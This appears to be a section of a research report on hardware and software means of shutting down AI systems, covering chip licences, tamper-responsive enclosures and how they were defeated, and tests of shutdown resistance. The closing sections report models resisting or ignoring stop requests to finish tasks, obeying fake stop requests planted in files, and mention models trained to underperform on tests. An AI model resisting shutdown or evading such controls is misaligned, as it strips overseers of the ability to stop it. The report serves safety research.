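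According to public documents, the H100 already has the necessary security features. It checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and does not load older versions, which implies that it has some memory that attackers can't easily change. Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six. Manufacturers could then send it to chips they had already sold.

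One program makes all the decisions, so a single flaw in it can unlock the chip. If the manufacturer signs a faulty version, owners can exploit the fault indefinitely by not installing the fix. Owners might also save up licences in case the regulator stops issuing them. Petrie would therefore have regulators issue new licences only to owners who prove they have used their old ones.

A shortage of secure memory could also slow a shutdown. The chip has to record which licences it has used, and Petrie thinks that only tens or hundreds of bits may be free for this. If each licence uses up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days on average, so a chip that is refused a new licence could keep running for that long.

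*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) also recommends firmware locks, but only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work, not as perfect security. Imperfect locks are sensible for export controls, since every disabled chip helps, but they are less useful for stopping an AI system that could keep running on the few chips where the lock had failed.

### A separate processor that enforces rules

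Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would put a separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) places this processor between the chip and the outside world, where it can inspect all the data and instructions that pass through. If someone breaks into the enclosure, a tamper response wipes the secret keys and can also destroy the AI chip. The tamper response is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

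Besides checking licences, the guarantee processor could halt a training run that had used too much computing power, or one whose model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. FlexHEG could therefore detect some dangers by itself, which the embedded blocks can't do. But Petrie and colleagues say it is still very difficult to design tests that work on a model trained to underperform on them.

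FlexHEG has the same problem with delay. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the processor could block the chip unless an update arrives about every three months. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that an owner with a three-month licence could ignore a new rule for three months. More frequent renewals would burden operators, especially at sites disconnected from the internet for security. One answer is a one-way data link, which lets licences in without letting anything out.

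The enclosure is also hard to build. AI chips give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through the enclosure without giving an intruder a way in. A larger enclosure with many chips is easier to design, but it is more likely to contain a chip that needs repair, and opening it for repairs weakens its security. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

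Ansari points out that a single enclosure is easier to strengthen than thousands of exposed blocks, but that the guarantee processor inside it is a single point of failure. Against an AI system, which can't physically break into the enclosure itself, the enclosure may matter less than the processor's software. That software has to be complex enough to evaluate training runs, and complex software tends to have more flaws than a circuit that only checks signatures.

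### A gate that approves each job

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a working gate between an ordinary processor and an accelerator, the part of a chip that does the heavy arithmetic for an AI model. The gate is related to the proposed off-switches but isn't one itself. A separate circuit board approves each job by encrypting it with a secret key and a serial number. The gate holds the job until it has checked all of it, then lets it run only once.

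El-Hadedy tested the gate on a small reconfigurable chip, with a language model as the workload. The gate let through all 21,000 jobs with a valid approval and blocked all 14,700 that contained changes or reused an old approval. Each check added about ten microseconds, so the 210 jobs in one pass through the model took about two milliseconds longer.

If the board stopped approving jobs, the accelerator would stop once it finished those already approved. This could be much faster than waiting for a day's allowance to run out. The gate is also better suited to stopping a hostile AI system than most other designs, since El-Hadedy assumes that the operating system and almost all other software may be working against it. But the results depend on trusted control of the gate's key, reset and configuration, and the tests did not cover physical attacks.

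The gate can verify that the board approved a job, but the job itself gives the board little basis for deciding whether to approve it. In this prototype, each job is one matrix multiplication, and a harmful AI agent uses the same multiplications as a harmless one.

### Slowing a chip down

Shutting a chip down completely can be hard to justify when the evidence of danger is weak. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, Princeton University, July 2026) proposes controls that would let the chip slow AI work by degrees. They restrict the chip's fast internal memory by making less of it available, delaying its responses or limiting how much data it can deliver.

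Ma and colleagues simulated these controls on a model of NVIDIA's A100 chip. Reducing one shared memory to an eighth of its size cut the speed at which a language model processes a prompt by 80 per cent, but the speed at which it writes the answer by only 3 per cent. Making the same memory eight times slower to respond cut writing speed by 80 per cent and prompt-processing speed by 3 per cent. An operator would therefore need both controls to slow the whole process. Six other kinds of program, including graphics and scientific calculations, generally slowed much less, although one was also sensitive to one of the controls.

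The slowest control took about 80,000 clock cycles to have its full effect. The paper gives this as about 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second, it is about 57 microseconds. Either delay would be short enough, since people take far longer to notice a problem and decide what to do.

Ma and colleagues treat the AI system as a possible adversary. They assume it may control the software on the machine but can't alter the chip, and they give software no access to the throttle. They don't specify how anyone would detect the danger, or whether the order to slow down would come from a detector on the chip or from an outside authority.

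A throttle that depends on an order from an outside authority is not fail-safe. If an AI system blocks the order, the chip continues at full speed, whereas a chip that needs licences would eventually stop. Ansari describes a RAND Corporation scheme that combines throttling with licensing by cutting a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. A slowed system can still do harm. At a fifth of its normal speed, an agent that needed two hours to break into a computer would need ten, and the delay helps only if someone uses it to stop the agent.

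### How close the designs are to use

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing AI hardware as currently deployable, near-term, requiring R&D, or speculative. Embedded off-switches, FlexHEG and hardware-enforced licences all require R&D, meaning they are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Ansari rates remote disablement as requiring R&D technically but speculative politically, because many countries would object to foreign control over their chips. Licensing that builds on security features already in commercial chips is near-term, but a version that could resist a government would require R&D.

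Controlling a chip's functions with a certificate has a precedent. Ansari notes that Intel already sells processors with features that customers unlock by licence. This shows that such a lock can work commercially, but few of Intel's customers would spend heavily to break it.

The table compares the designs, assuming that an outside authority controls the throttle.

| Design | What stops or slows the chip | If the connection is cut | Most advanced evidence |
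|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded blocks | The allowance runs out | It stops when the allowance ends | Design on paper |
| Firmware licences | The allowance runs out | It stops when the licences run out | Design on paper, for existing chips |
| FlexHEG | A broken rule or missed renewal | It stops at the next deadline | Prototype that measures power use |
| Job gate | No approved jobs | It stops after the approved jobs | Working prototype on a small chip |
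| Throttling | An order to slow down | It continues at full speed | Simulation |

New chip hardware takes years to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years for widespread use. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding FlexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years, and that the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in advanced AI work. On these estimates, a manufacturer that started in December 2026 would finish between 2030 and 2034. Petrie and Aarne had wanted large-scale use by 2027, before companies finished most of the data centres they were planning. They suggest a quicker route, which is to replace the network card that connects each chip to the others. This would not require a new AI chip.

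More money could shorten some of this work, but it would not solve every problem. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. It lists resistance to physical tampering and protection of chip owners' secrets among the open challenges. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of FlexHEG is feasible, but they say early versions may have to compromise on security.

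### NVIDIA's objection and OpenAI's request

The designs need the cooperation of chip manufacturers, and NVIDIA, the most important one, is opposed. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it says that its chips have no kill switches and should not have any. It argues that a hacker who took control of a kill switch could do enormous damage, because its processors run medical scanners and air-traffic radar as well as AI systems. It also argues that kill switches would make customers stop trusting American technology, and compares them to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

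NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted messages but gave the government a way to read them, and researchers soon found serious flaws in it. The company concludes that any built-in control of this kind creates a single point of failure.

This objection is strongest against secret controls and switches that one party can operate alone. These proposals are public, and Petrie and colleagues want FlexHEG to be open source so that anyone can inspect it. The embedded blocks also avoid a single point of failure on the chip, but the signing keys are still one, and NVIDIA's concern about hackers applies fully to them. Limiting the blocks to chips made for large AI data centres would protect scanners and radar, but not a hospital that depends on an AI service.

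NVIDIA also has a commercial interest in selling chips that customers fully control. That incentive could change if governments let NVIDIA sell locked chips to countries that can't buy unlocked ones, as Petrie suggested in 2024.

OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, has called for AI hardware to include real-time kill switches in AI clusters, sensors for abnormal behaviour, and secure ways of running programs on the chips. According to TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Ho told an industry conference that current safety work is mostly in software and assumes that the hardware is secure and that people can pull the plug. Ho wanted to make sure people could do so because "the models are really devious", but didn't say that it was impossible.

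Ho and NVIDIA disagree less than they seem to. NVIDIA mainly objects to outsiders disabling a customer's chips without consent, while Ho was speaking for a customer that wants to be able to stop its own systems. A switch that the customer controls would meet much of NVIDIA's objection, but it would be useless if the customer refused to use it.

### A system that already has its licences

Petrie's design is mainly meant to stop a secret, well-funded group, perhaps with a billion dollars, from unlocking large numbers of chips without permission. The more ambitious version is meant to resist a government that tries the same thing. In both cases the adversary has the chips but no licences. An AI system in its developer's own data centre runs on chips that are already licensed, so it doesn't need to defeat any of the blocks as long as the authoriser keeps renewing the licences.

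Some of the protection still applies, because the blocks don't rely on anything outside themselves, including the rest of the chip. Even an AI system that had taken over every computer in the building couldn't create a valid licence without the signing keys or a flaw in the blocks. This is an improvement on a stop command that has to pass through software the system may control.

The embedded design relies on others to detect danger, and Petrie explicitly leaves out how the authoriser would decide whether to grant a licence. Software would have to make nearly all the decisions, because a cluster of 100,000 chips with 1,000 blocks each would need 100 million licences a day. If that software approves requests by default, the dead man's switch works much like an ordinary stop button, because somebody has to notice the danger and tell the software to refuse. The chips' owner would also have a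 strong financial reason to argue against refusal.

The authoriser refuses licences to chips, not to AI systems, so it has to know which chips a system is using or else halt the whole data centre and everything else that runs there. If the system can move between data centres, the authoriser may have to refuse licences at all of them.

The design makes the signal simpler, since nobody has to send the chip a stop order, and it could make the cut-off hard to bypass. Confirming the shutdown is harder. A chip that stops requesting licences may have halted, or someone may have disabled its blocks. To find out which, someone would have to inspect the chip or measure its power use. Even if the chip has halted, a copy of the system could be running on older chips that never had the blocks, and these would remain common for years after the first locked chips went on sale.

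## Laboratory tests of tamper-responsive hardware

Some proposed AI chips would sit in sealed enclosures that erase the cryptographic keys inside when someone breaks in. These enclosures are at an early stage of development, but armed forces and banks have used smaller ones for decades, and researchers have spent years trying to defeat them. In the best-documented case, researchers found no way through the physical defences and extracted the keys through the software instead.

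### From codebooks to bank computers

Navies used to weight their codebooks so that they would sink when a crew facing capture threw them overboard. One American cipher machine of the Second World War came with an incendiary charge to destroy it. *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, notes that enemies still often captured keys in surprise attacks, because these methods depended on someone acting in time. Engineers therefore built cipher machines that erased their own settings when anyone opened the case.

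The Walker family sold US Navy keys and cipher machine designs to the Soviet Union for more than 20 years. According to *Cryptographic processors* (Anderson, Bond and colleagues, 2005), this convinced the US National Security Agency that cipher machines should also resist dishonest insiders who had permission to handle the keys.

When banks introduced cash machines, they worried that an employee who learned the right key could work out the PINs of thousands of customers. They moved their keys into hardware security modules, small computers in strong metal boxes. The earliest civilian one that Anderson and colleagues know of, the IBM 3848, was a steel cabinet with switches that cleared the key memory whenever someone opened it.

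Maintenance was the weak point, because a technician had to replace the memory's battery every year or two. Anderson and colleagues say that a technician could easily disable the alarm on one visit and take the keys on the next. The module would have worked normally between visits, so its owner would have had no reason to suspect anything. Banks also split the master key between two managers so that neither could misuse it alone. But *Tamper Resistance* says that managers often gave both parts to the engineer to save themselves the bother, partly because senior men thought that typing was beneath them.

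### The layers of the IBM 4758

IBM designed its 4758 security module, a card that cost about $4,000 and plugs into an ordinary computer, to withstand physical tampering. Its batteries are outside the sealed part that holds the keys, so a technician can change them without opening it. *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758* (2001), a University of Cambridge website by Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, explains most of the layers in this table.

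| Layer | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Hard potting compound | Makes clean cutting difficult and hides the sensing circuit, which looks much like it |
| Membrane with four overlapping zigzag circuits | Detects drilling or cutting, which breaks a circuit |
| Temperature sensor | Detects chilling, which makes memory keep its contents after the power goes off |
| Radiation sensor | Detects X-rays, which can have a similar effect |
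| Voltage sensor | Detects an abnormal power supply |
| Aluminium shield and power filter | Stop electrical signals that could give away the keys, but detect nothing |
| Battery-backed memory | Holds the secrets, and loses them when an alarm cuts its power |

The IBM 4758 card erases its secrets without using software. *Building the IBM 4758 Secure Coprocessor* (Dyer, Lindemann and colleagues, 2001) explains that software would be too slow and unreliable for this.

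Memory can be hard to erase. In one older module that had held the same keys for years, about 90 per cent of the relevant bits returned to their old values when someone switched it back on, which was enough to recover the keys. The 4758's designers also couldn't be sure there would be enough power to erase its long-term storage during an attack, so they encrypted the data there and kept the encryption key in the battery-backed memory, which the card can clear quickly.

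An owner can't easily proof-test this mechanism, because a successful test wipes the card. A broken wire in the membrane sets off the alarm, so that part is fail-safe, but a fault in the circuit that clears the memory could stay hidden for the card's whole life. If such faults arise once per million hours and the card is in service for ten years, the average chance that it fails to erase its secrets when it should is about 4 per cent. That is roughly ten times the figure for a breaker with the same fault rate that is tested annually. The manufacturer can test sample cards to destruction, which reveals design flaws but can't detect a fault in the card that holds the keys.

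### What the certificate covered

The 4758 was the first device to reach Level 4, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, a US government standard for equipment that holds cryptographic keys. *Validating a High-Performance, Programmable Secure Coprocessor* (Smith, Perez and colleagues, 1999) describes the levels and the tests. Level 1 requires no physical security, Level 2 a little, and Level 3 is supposed to require a lot. At Level 4, the device must resist every physical attack that an independent laboratory tries, and the manufacturer must prove mathematically that the software follows its security rules.

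There was a large gap between the top two levels, 3 and 4. According to *Tamper Resistance*, experts often found Level 3 devices easy to attack, and many of the better commercial products fell between the two levels. A buyer who chose a Level 3 device could therefore get much less protection than the numbering suggests.

The hardest question in testing the 4758's hardware was how small a hole it had to detect. Read literally, Level 4 required it to detect a hole of any size, which no laboratory could test. IBM, the laboratory and the US standards agency eventually agreed on a specification that accounted for the best drilling technology available. The test result therefore depended on the drilling tools of the late 1990s. Weingart, one of the card's designers, wrote in *Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems* that physical security technology needs constant review and improvement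 to keep up.

Attackers' tools have since become easier to get. According to *Tamper Resistance*, anyone can now rent, for about $100 an hour, a machine that cuts and rewires chips with an ion beam. In 2018, Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge exposed a working, battery-powered chip in a commercial security device protected by wires in epoxy, an older design related to the 4758's membrane. A tamper-responsive enclosure can thus become less secure over the years even if every part still works, and no proof test of the enclosure would show it.

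IBM's documentation came to nearly 1,000 pages, and Smith and colleagues say the formal work on the software alone was longer and more complex than two doctoral theses. They had a computer check the software proof because people can overlook errors in a system that looks correct. The proof covered the built-in software that controls which programs the card will load and how it responds to power cuts, faults and tampering, but not the programs that customers ran on top of it.

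Most customers ran IBM's banking program, the Common Cryptographic Architecture. The University of Cambridge researchers point out that the hardware and built-in software had passed validation at Level 4 and the operating system at Level 3, but nobody had validated the banking program. A bank would have needed considerable expertise to realise this from the marketing.

### How the keys got out

In November 2001, Bond and Clayton announced that they could extract keys from a 4758 running the banking program. According to the University of Cambridge website, an insider needed about 20 minutes with the card, one particular permission, a standard $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. Their later paper, *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, gives the time with the card as a single ten-minute session.

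The banking program accepted some commands that, used together, released information the card should have kept secret. The sensors had nothing to detect because nobody drilled, chilled or opened the card. The flaw was in the program's specification, so even a flawless implementation would have had it.

IBM replied that the method would be "infeasible in realistic system implementations", because a well-run bank wouldn't let an insider run programs of their choice and carry away the results. It also said that the certification was unaffected, and the University of Cambridge researchers agreed on that point. They read the first part of the reply as admitting that someone could bypass the card's protections, and assuming that the bank would have other controls on access. Such controls would certainly have helped, since the researchers thought that only three or four people in a bank might have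 the necessary privileges, but banks bought the 4758 largely to protect against such people.

The researchers say they had told IBM about this type of attack almost a year earlier. In February 2002, IBM released a fix that split a sensitive task between two people, so no single person could tamper with a key. The update also included settings that turned the security fixes off, for customers who wanted the update for other reasons. A bank could therefore run the latest version and still be vulnerable.

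Todd Arnold (2002) of IBM wrote on Bugtraq, a mailing list about security flaws, that no one had reported an attack on a 4758 by this method. The lack of reports is reassuring but not conclusive, because the Cambridge researchers had warned that such a theft would leave no evidence on the card.

The physical defences have a much better record. *Tamper Resistance* reports that Anderson and his students tried hard to break the 4758 between 2000 and 2005 but never found a way to defeat its hardware. Anderson and colleagues conclude that spending more on a security module can greatly reduce the risk of attacks that need physical access. But many attacks that use only a device's normal inputs and outputs work equally well however good the hardware is.

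Other manufacturers had similar problems. In 2019, Gabriel Campana and Jean-Baptiste Bédrune found a software flaw in another company's security module that let them install their own firmware and read out all its secrets. Some banks now put firewalls around their security modules. New functions repeatedly cause problems. Visa sometimes required modules to support new operations, which could introduce the same weakness into every manufacturer's products at once (a common-cause failure).

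A shutdown device should accept as few commands as possible. A networked breaker might have separate commands for testing, maintenance and software updates. Even if each command is reasonable on its own, the designers would have to show that no combination leaves the power on when it should be off. A breaker whose only command is to open would be much easier to check.

### Certified payment terminals

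The 4758 was an expensive product with a first-class design team, and cheaper devices with weaker certificates have done worse. In *Thinking inside the box*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008) studied two of the most widely used card-payment terminals in British shops, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. They bought two of each online for less than $20 apiece, then used one of each to study the design and the other to test an attack.

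Both models had passed Visa's security evaluation. A terminal could pass if, for example, adding a device to steal PINs would take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000. Drimer and colleagues defeated both models with household objects and simple electronics, and with practice they could make the connection in minutes. They repeated the test in a London shop for a BBC programme and captured a journalist's card details and PIN without setting off the alarm.

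Most of the alarms worked as designed and protected the keys of banks and merchants well, but the customer's PIN travelled unencrypted over an inadequately protected connection. A data centre could make a similar mistake by fitting an alarm to the breaker's cabinet but leaving the line that carries the shutdown order exposed.

The study shows that certification could miss a serious flaw in a popular product. It covered only two models, too few to establish how common such flaws were across the industry.

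Nobody had been responsible for the whole system. An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that individual parts met or exceeded best practice, but that their designers had no guidance on how the parts fitted together. The core specifications for the card system were 726 pages long, with another 2,126 pages on testing. Drimer and colleagues recommended a document short enough that every designer would read it, listing each threat and the part that deals with it. A shutdown system that combines a detector, an authoriser, a network and a breaker from different suppliers would need a similar document.

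The terminals kept their certificates after the study. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities*, report that they notified the industry of their findings three months before publishing, but that no terminals were to be withdrawn. The UK banks' trade body, APACS, refused to revoke its approval of the Ingenico terminal, which it had based on a secret report from a laboratory it would not name. Merchants bought terminals from a bank-approved list, but customers could bear the losses, because banks often accused them of carelessness or fraud. An AI developer choosing its own shutdown hardware would have a similar conflict of interest, since most of the harm from a failed shutdown might fall on others.

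### False alarms, cold and heat

Tamper sensors also react to harmless events. *Tamper Resistance* lists vibration, power surges and electromagnetic interference as causes of false alarms, and describes temperature as the worst cause. Memory can hold its contents for several seconds without power below about −20 °C, so a secure module has to treat severe cold as an attack. The hold of a cargo plane can reach −40 °C, which is cold enough to trigger the sensors during shipping. Some modules that Anderson's group bought on eBay were dead when they arrived.

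If real attacks are rare, nearly all alarms will be false even with good sensors. Suppose each enclosure averages one false alarm every 1,000 years and one real break-in every 100,000 years. A data centre with 100,000 enclosures would then have about 100 false alarms and one real break-in a year. If each alarm destroyed an AI chip, the operator would soon ask for less sensitive sensors, which would also miss more attacks.

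One family of smartcards had a sensor to detect an abnormally slow clock, which could indicate an attack. The clock also fluctuated whenever a card powered up, and this caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using the sensor. The cards still contained the sensor, so a list of their security features would not have shown that it was unused.

Another drawback is that someone has to replace the battery before it runs out, because a flat battery erases the secrets just as tampering does. This failure is safe for a bank that has a copy of its keys, but the module stays out of service until someone reloads them.

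Sealing a device also traps its heat. Dyer and colleagues say this limited the speed of the components in the 4758, which used a 486 processor, common in desktop computers in the early 1990s. AI chips run far hotter, so heat is a harder problem for designers of their enclosures.

### Erasing a secret and stopping a machine

Erasing a secret in response to tampering stops a machine only if the machine needs that secret to work. Dyer and colleagues say that a 4758 that had lost its secrets "might still run the same application software", although it could no longer prove its identity or read its protected data. Anderson and colleagues say instead that the card makes itself inoperable. A bank's keys would be safe either way, but a shutdown mechanism needs the machine to stop working.

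Anderson and colleagues also describe machines that sell prepaid electricity, which are a closer precedent. Each one contains a security module with a credit limit. When the machine has sold that much electricity, it stops until the power company sends an encrypted message to reload it, much as an AI chip would stop without a new usage licence. If someone tampers with the counter, the module is supposed to erase its keys, which would shut the machine down because it can't sell anything without them.

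An AI developer could imitate this by encrypting a model and keeping the key in a tamper-responsive module. Erasing the key would prevent anyone from loading that encrypted copy again. But a copy already loaded in the chips' memory would keep running until someone cut the power, and an unencrypted copy elsewhere would be unaffected. Petrie's embedded off-switches couldn't use this method, because their blocks hold no secret to erase.

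Tamper sensors are also designed to detect an attacker outside the box. An AI system already running on the protected chips, or on computers connected to them, would not need to break in physically. It could instead use commands that the hardware was built to accept, as the Cambridge researchers did with the 4758. The 4758's strong record against physical attack is therefore little evidence of how well it would withstand an AI system, and the weakness in its banking program is more relevant.

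Physical protection would still matter if an AI system persuaded or paid someone to open the enclosure, or if its operators wanted to keep it running. Current AI hardware offers little protection in such cases. Ansari noted in April 2026 that confidential computing, a set of protected modes in current processors, is generally not designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks. It mainly protects a cloud customer's data from other software on the same machine.

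### Tamper evidence as a more realistic standard

Since no enclosure is certain to keep everyone out, Ansari argues for the less demanding standard of tamper evidence backed by inspection. The model for this is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material. It uses records of declared material, inspections, cameras and satellite images, but it can't switch off a reactor.

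How strong the protection needs to be would depend on the opponent. For companies and criminals, it would need to make cheating cost more than following the rules. Governments could probably defeat it, but the risk of inspectors noticing might deter them. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, although it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

Tamper evidence also has to be reliable. Drimer and colleagues note that seals are hard to make without leaving some trivial way to bypass them, and that they are of very little use if the people who see them don't know what tampering looks like. Shop staff were not trained to check payment terminals. The makers of some earlier bank modules relied on a guard to watch the visiting engineer, but according to *Tamper Resistance*, a guard on the minimum wage probably couldn't tell whether a specialist was using the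 right tools.

The main objection is that finding a broken seal after an AI system has escaped is too late to prevent the escape. The threat of being caught may not deter the system either. A government has to live with the consequences, whereas an AI system might already have achieved its aim or be running somewhere else.

Random inspections are also less likely to catch tampering when an opponent needs to alter only a few devices. A country that wanted to train a large AI model in secret would need many unlocked chips. If it had altered 1 per cent of 100,000 chips, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, provided the tampering was visible. But an opponent who wanted to prevent a shutdown might need to disable only one breaker. If inspectors examined 300 of 100,000 devices at random, their chance of finding that breaker would be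 0.3 per cent.

A data centre has far fewer main breakers than chips, so inspectors could check every breaker before a risky experiment starts. Staff would keep the AI system off until the inspectors had examined the seals and seen each breaker open. These checks would provide evidence in time to prevent harm, but they wouldn't detect tampering during the experiment. The inspectors would need to understand the equipment well enough to recognise a bypass, and they shouldn't report to the people who want the experiment to go ahead.

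## Tests and incidents involving AI systems and shutdown

A breaker or a sealed enclosure is more likely to work if the AI system never tries to get around it. Since 2025, researchers have tested whether AI models let people stop them. Most of these tests use a software command or a written request to shut the model down, so they measure how readily a model interferes or keeps working, not how reliable a hardware switch would be.

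### Palisade's maths test

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, ran the best-known test in 2025. A model solved a series of maths problems on an isolated computer, requesting each one with a command. Partway through, the model received a message saying that its next request would shut the computer down. If the model answered later problems anyway, the researchers counted this as resistance.

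Thorstad reports results for thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. When the researchers added that Grok 4 should comply even if doing so interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when they wrote that the shutdown instruction took priority over every other instruction.

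According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, most of the models Palisade tested were also more likely to resist shutdown when the shutdown instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message. Developers usually put their firmest rules there, so an operator following ordinary good practice could make resistance more likely.

### Clearer instructions

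Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 1,000 runs for each set of instructions. Their paper, *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, uses a stricter measure than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model triggered the shutdown immediately. A model that first tried to save its work therefore failed.

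Gemini complied with shutdown in 7 per cent of runs when its instructions didn't mention it, and in 84 per cent when instructed to allow it. It complied in all 1,000 runs when the instructions explained how to comply and gave shutdown priority over everything else. Adding that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one made no difference. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with these clearer instructions.

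A one-week replication published by BlueDot, an organisation that runs AI safety courses, found the same pattern after testing o4-mini 100 times with each set of instructions. The model resisted shutdown in none of the runs with DeepMind's wording and in about 15 per cent of those with Palisade's, compared with 23.4 per cent in Palisade's own 1,000 runs.

A model that never resists shutdown in a test may still do so on rare occasions. If it resists in none of 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance could be as high as about 0.3 per cent, or about 3 per cent if there were only 100 runs. At a rate of 0.3 per cent, a company that stopped its agents 10,000 times a year could have about 30 failures, even if real shutdowns were just like the test.

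Thorstad cites DeepMind's result as one of several reasons for caution about Palisade's. Palisade's test used one harmless task, and most of the resistance that remained after clear instructions came from one model, Grok 4. But neither DeepMind nor BlueDot included Grok 4 in their follow-ups, so these experiments don't show whether their wording would have worked on it.

### Why the models resisted

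DeepMind tested for self-preservation, meaning that a model tries to stay on for its own sake, by moving the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models then complied every time, even with the original instructions. A model that valued staying on should still have resisted, and should have resisted more when it faced replacement. DeepMind doesn't rule out a mild preference for staying on, but this test gives little evidence of one.

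Pursuit of the task fits the results better, and Palisade's researchers also favour this explanation, titling their published paper *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. Thorstad finds the behaviour unsurprising because the models were told to finish the problems and had no reason to think the shutdown was more than an interruption. In the off-switch game, by contrast, a human who presses the switch gives the machine evidence that its plan is bad.

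DeepMind attributes the resistance to shutdown to ambiguous instructions. The models had two conflicting orders and no indication of which mattered more. This explains why clear priorities worked so well, but it is less convincing for Grok 4, which resisted in two-thirds of runs even after the researchers had addressed the conflict directly.

Commenters on DeepMind's post disagreed about whether ambiguous instructions fully explained the models' resistance to shutdown. One objected that a clear instruction may outweigh a model's reasons for avoiding shutdown without removing them, and expected those reasons to grow stronger as companies train models on longer tasks. One of the investigators replied that the models' instructions and the details of this task were enough to explain the results. An experiment could help settle the question by making the unfinished task more important while keeping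 it clear that shutdown takes priority. If the models resisted again, ambiguity could not be the whole explanation.

A model may also be play-acting, treating the shutdown as part of a puzzle. This possibility appeared in Gemini's written reasoning in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply, and in 89 per cent of the failures that followed an instruction to allow shutdown. Researchers can test for play-acting by making the situation look more real.

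These explanations call for different precautions. If ambiguous instructions cause the resistance, an operator can fix most of the problem by writing clearer ones. If a model resists in order to finish its work, the danger lasts until the work is done, which could take months for an agent on a long project. Only self-preservation would give an idle system a reason to interfere with its circuit breaker.

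### A red button on a robot dog

Palisade Research extended the test to a physical robot in February 2026. In its *Technical Report*, a language model controlled a robot dog that patrolled a room, and could see through the dog's camera. The room contained a big red button labelled "DOG SHUTDOWN". In 3 of 10 trials on the real robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials, the model saw someone press the button and acted to prevent the shutdown. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate in simulation but didn't bring it to zero.

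Ten trials are too few to give a precise rate, since three out of ten is consistent with a true rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. But the experiment shows that the behaviour isn't confined to maths problems on a simulated computer.

The button in Palisade's experiment was physical, but the shutdown still depended on software that was meant to turn the robot off at its next action, so the model had a moment to respond. The emergency stop on a factory saw opens the motor's circuit directly, and a model would have no time to respond after someone pressed it. The model could still interfere beforehand if it had access to the button or to the people who maintain it, but Palisade's experiment didn't test that.

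### Seven models and 63,000 stop requests

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of whether models stop when asked. It inserted a request to stop into recordings of AI agents at work and tracked what each model did next. The test used 50 tasks from each of three collections: bug fixes (SWE-bench Verified), command-line work (Terminal-Bench 2) and recorded sessions with real software developers (SWE-chat). Seven models each received six differently worded requests at ten points in every task, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

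Models failed to comply with 0.8 per cent of stop requests on bug fixes, 3.6 per cent on command-line work and 1.4 per cent in the developer sessions. In an earlier round, the researchers left out the signature and hid fake stop requests in files that the models read. The table gives the results for command-line work.

| Model | Didn't stop, signature available | Didn't stop, no signature | Obeyed a fake request |
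|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B (Alibaba) | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without a signature, models face the same conflict as the designer of a breaker, between missing genuine requests to stop and acting on false ones. Gemini rarely ignored a genuine request but stopped for most of the fake ones, while Fable 5 ignored almost all the fakes and nearly a quarter of the genuine requests. Doubting an unsigned message is sensible, since anyone could have written it. Adding a signature removed most of this doubt, and non-compliance fell for nearly every model.

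Based on the published percentages, models still carried on in roughly 300 of the 63,000 trials after verifying that the signature was genuine. Some wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first. Warning a model that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and must stop now sometimes had the opposite effect. Kimi replied to one such warning, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort these stated reasons, and they caution that the reasons may not be the real causes.

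On bug fixes and command-line work, most of the models that failed to comply issued the next command without refusing or asking for a delay. An operator who watched only for refusals would miss these cases, so the confirm step has to check whether the work has stopped, whatever the model replies.

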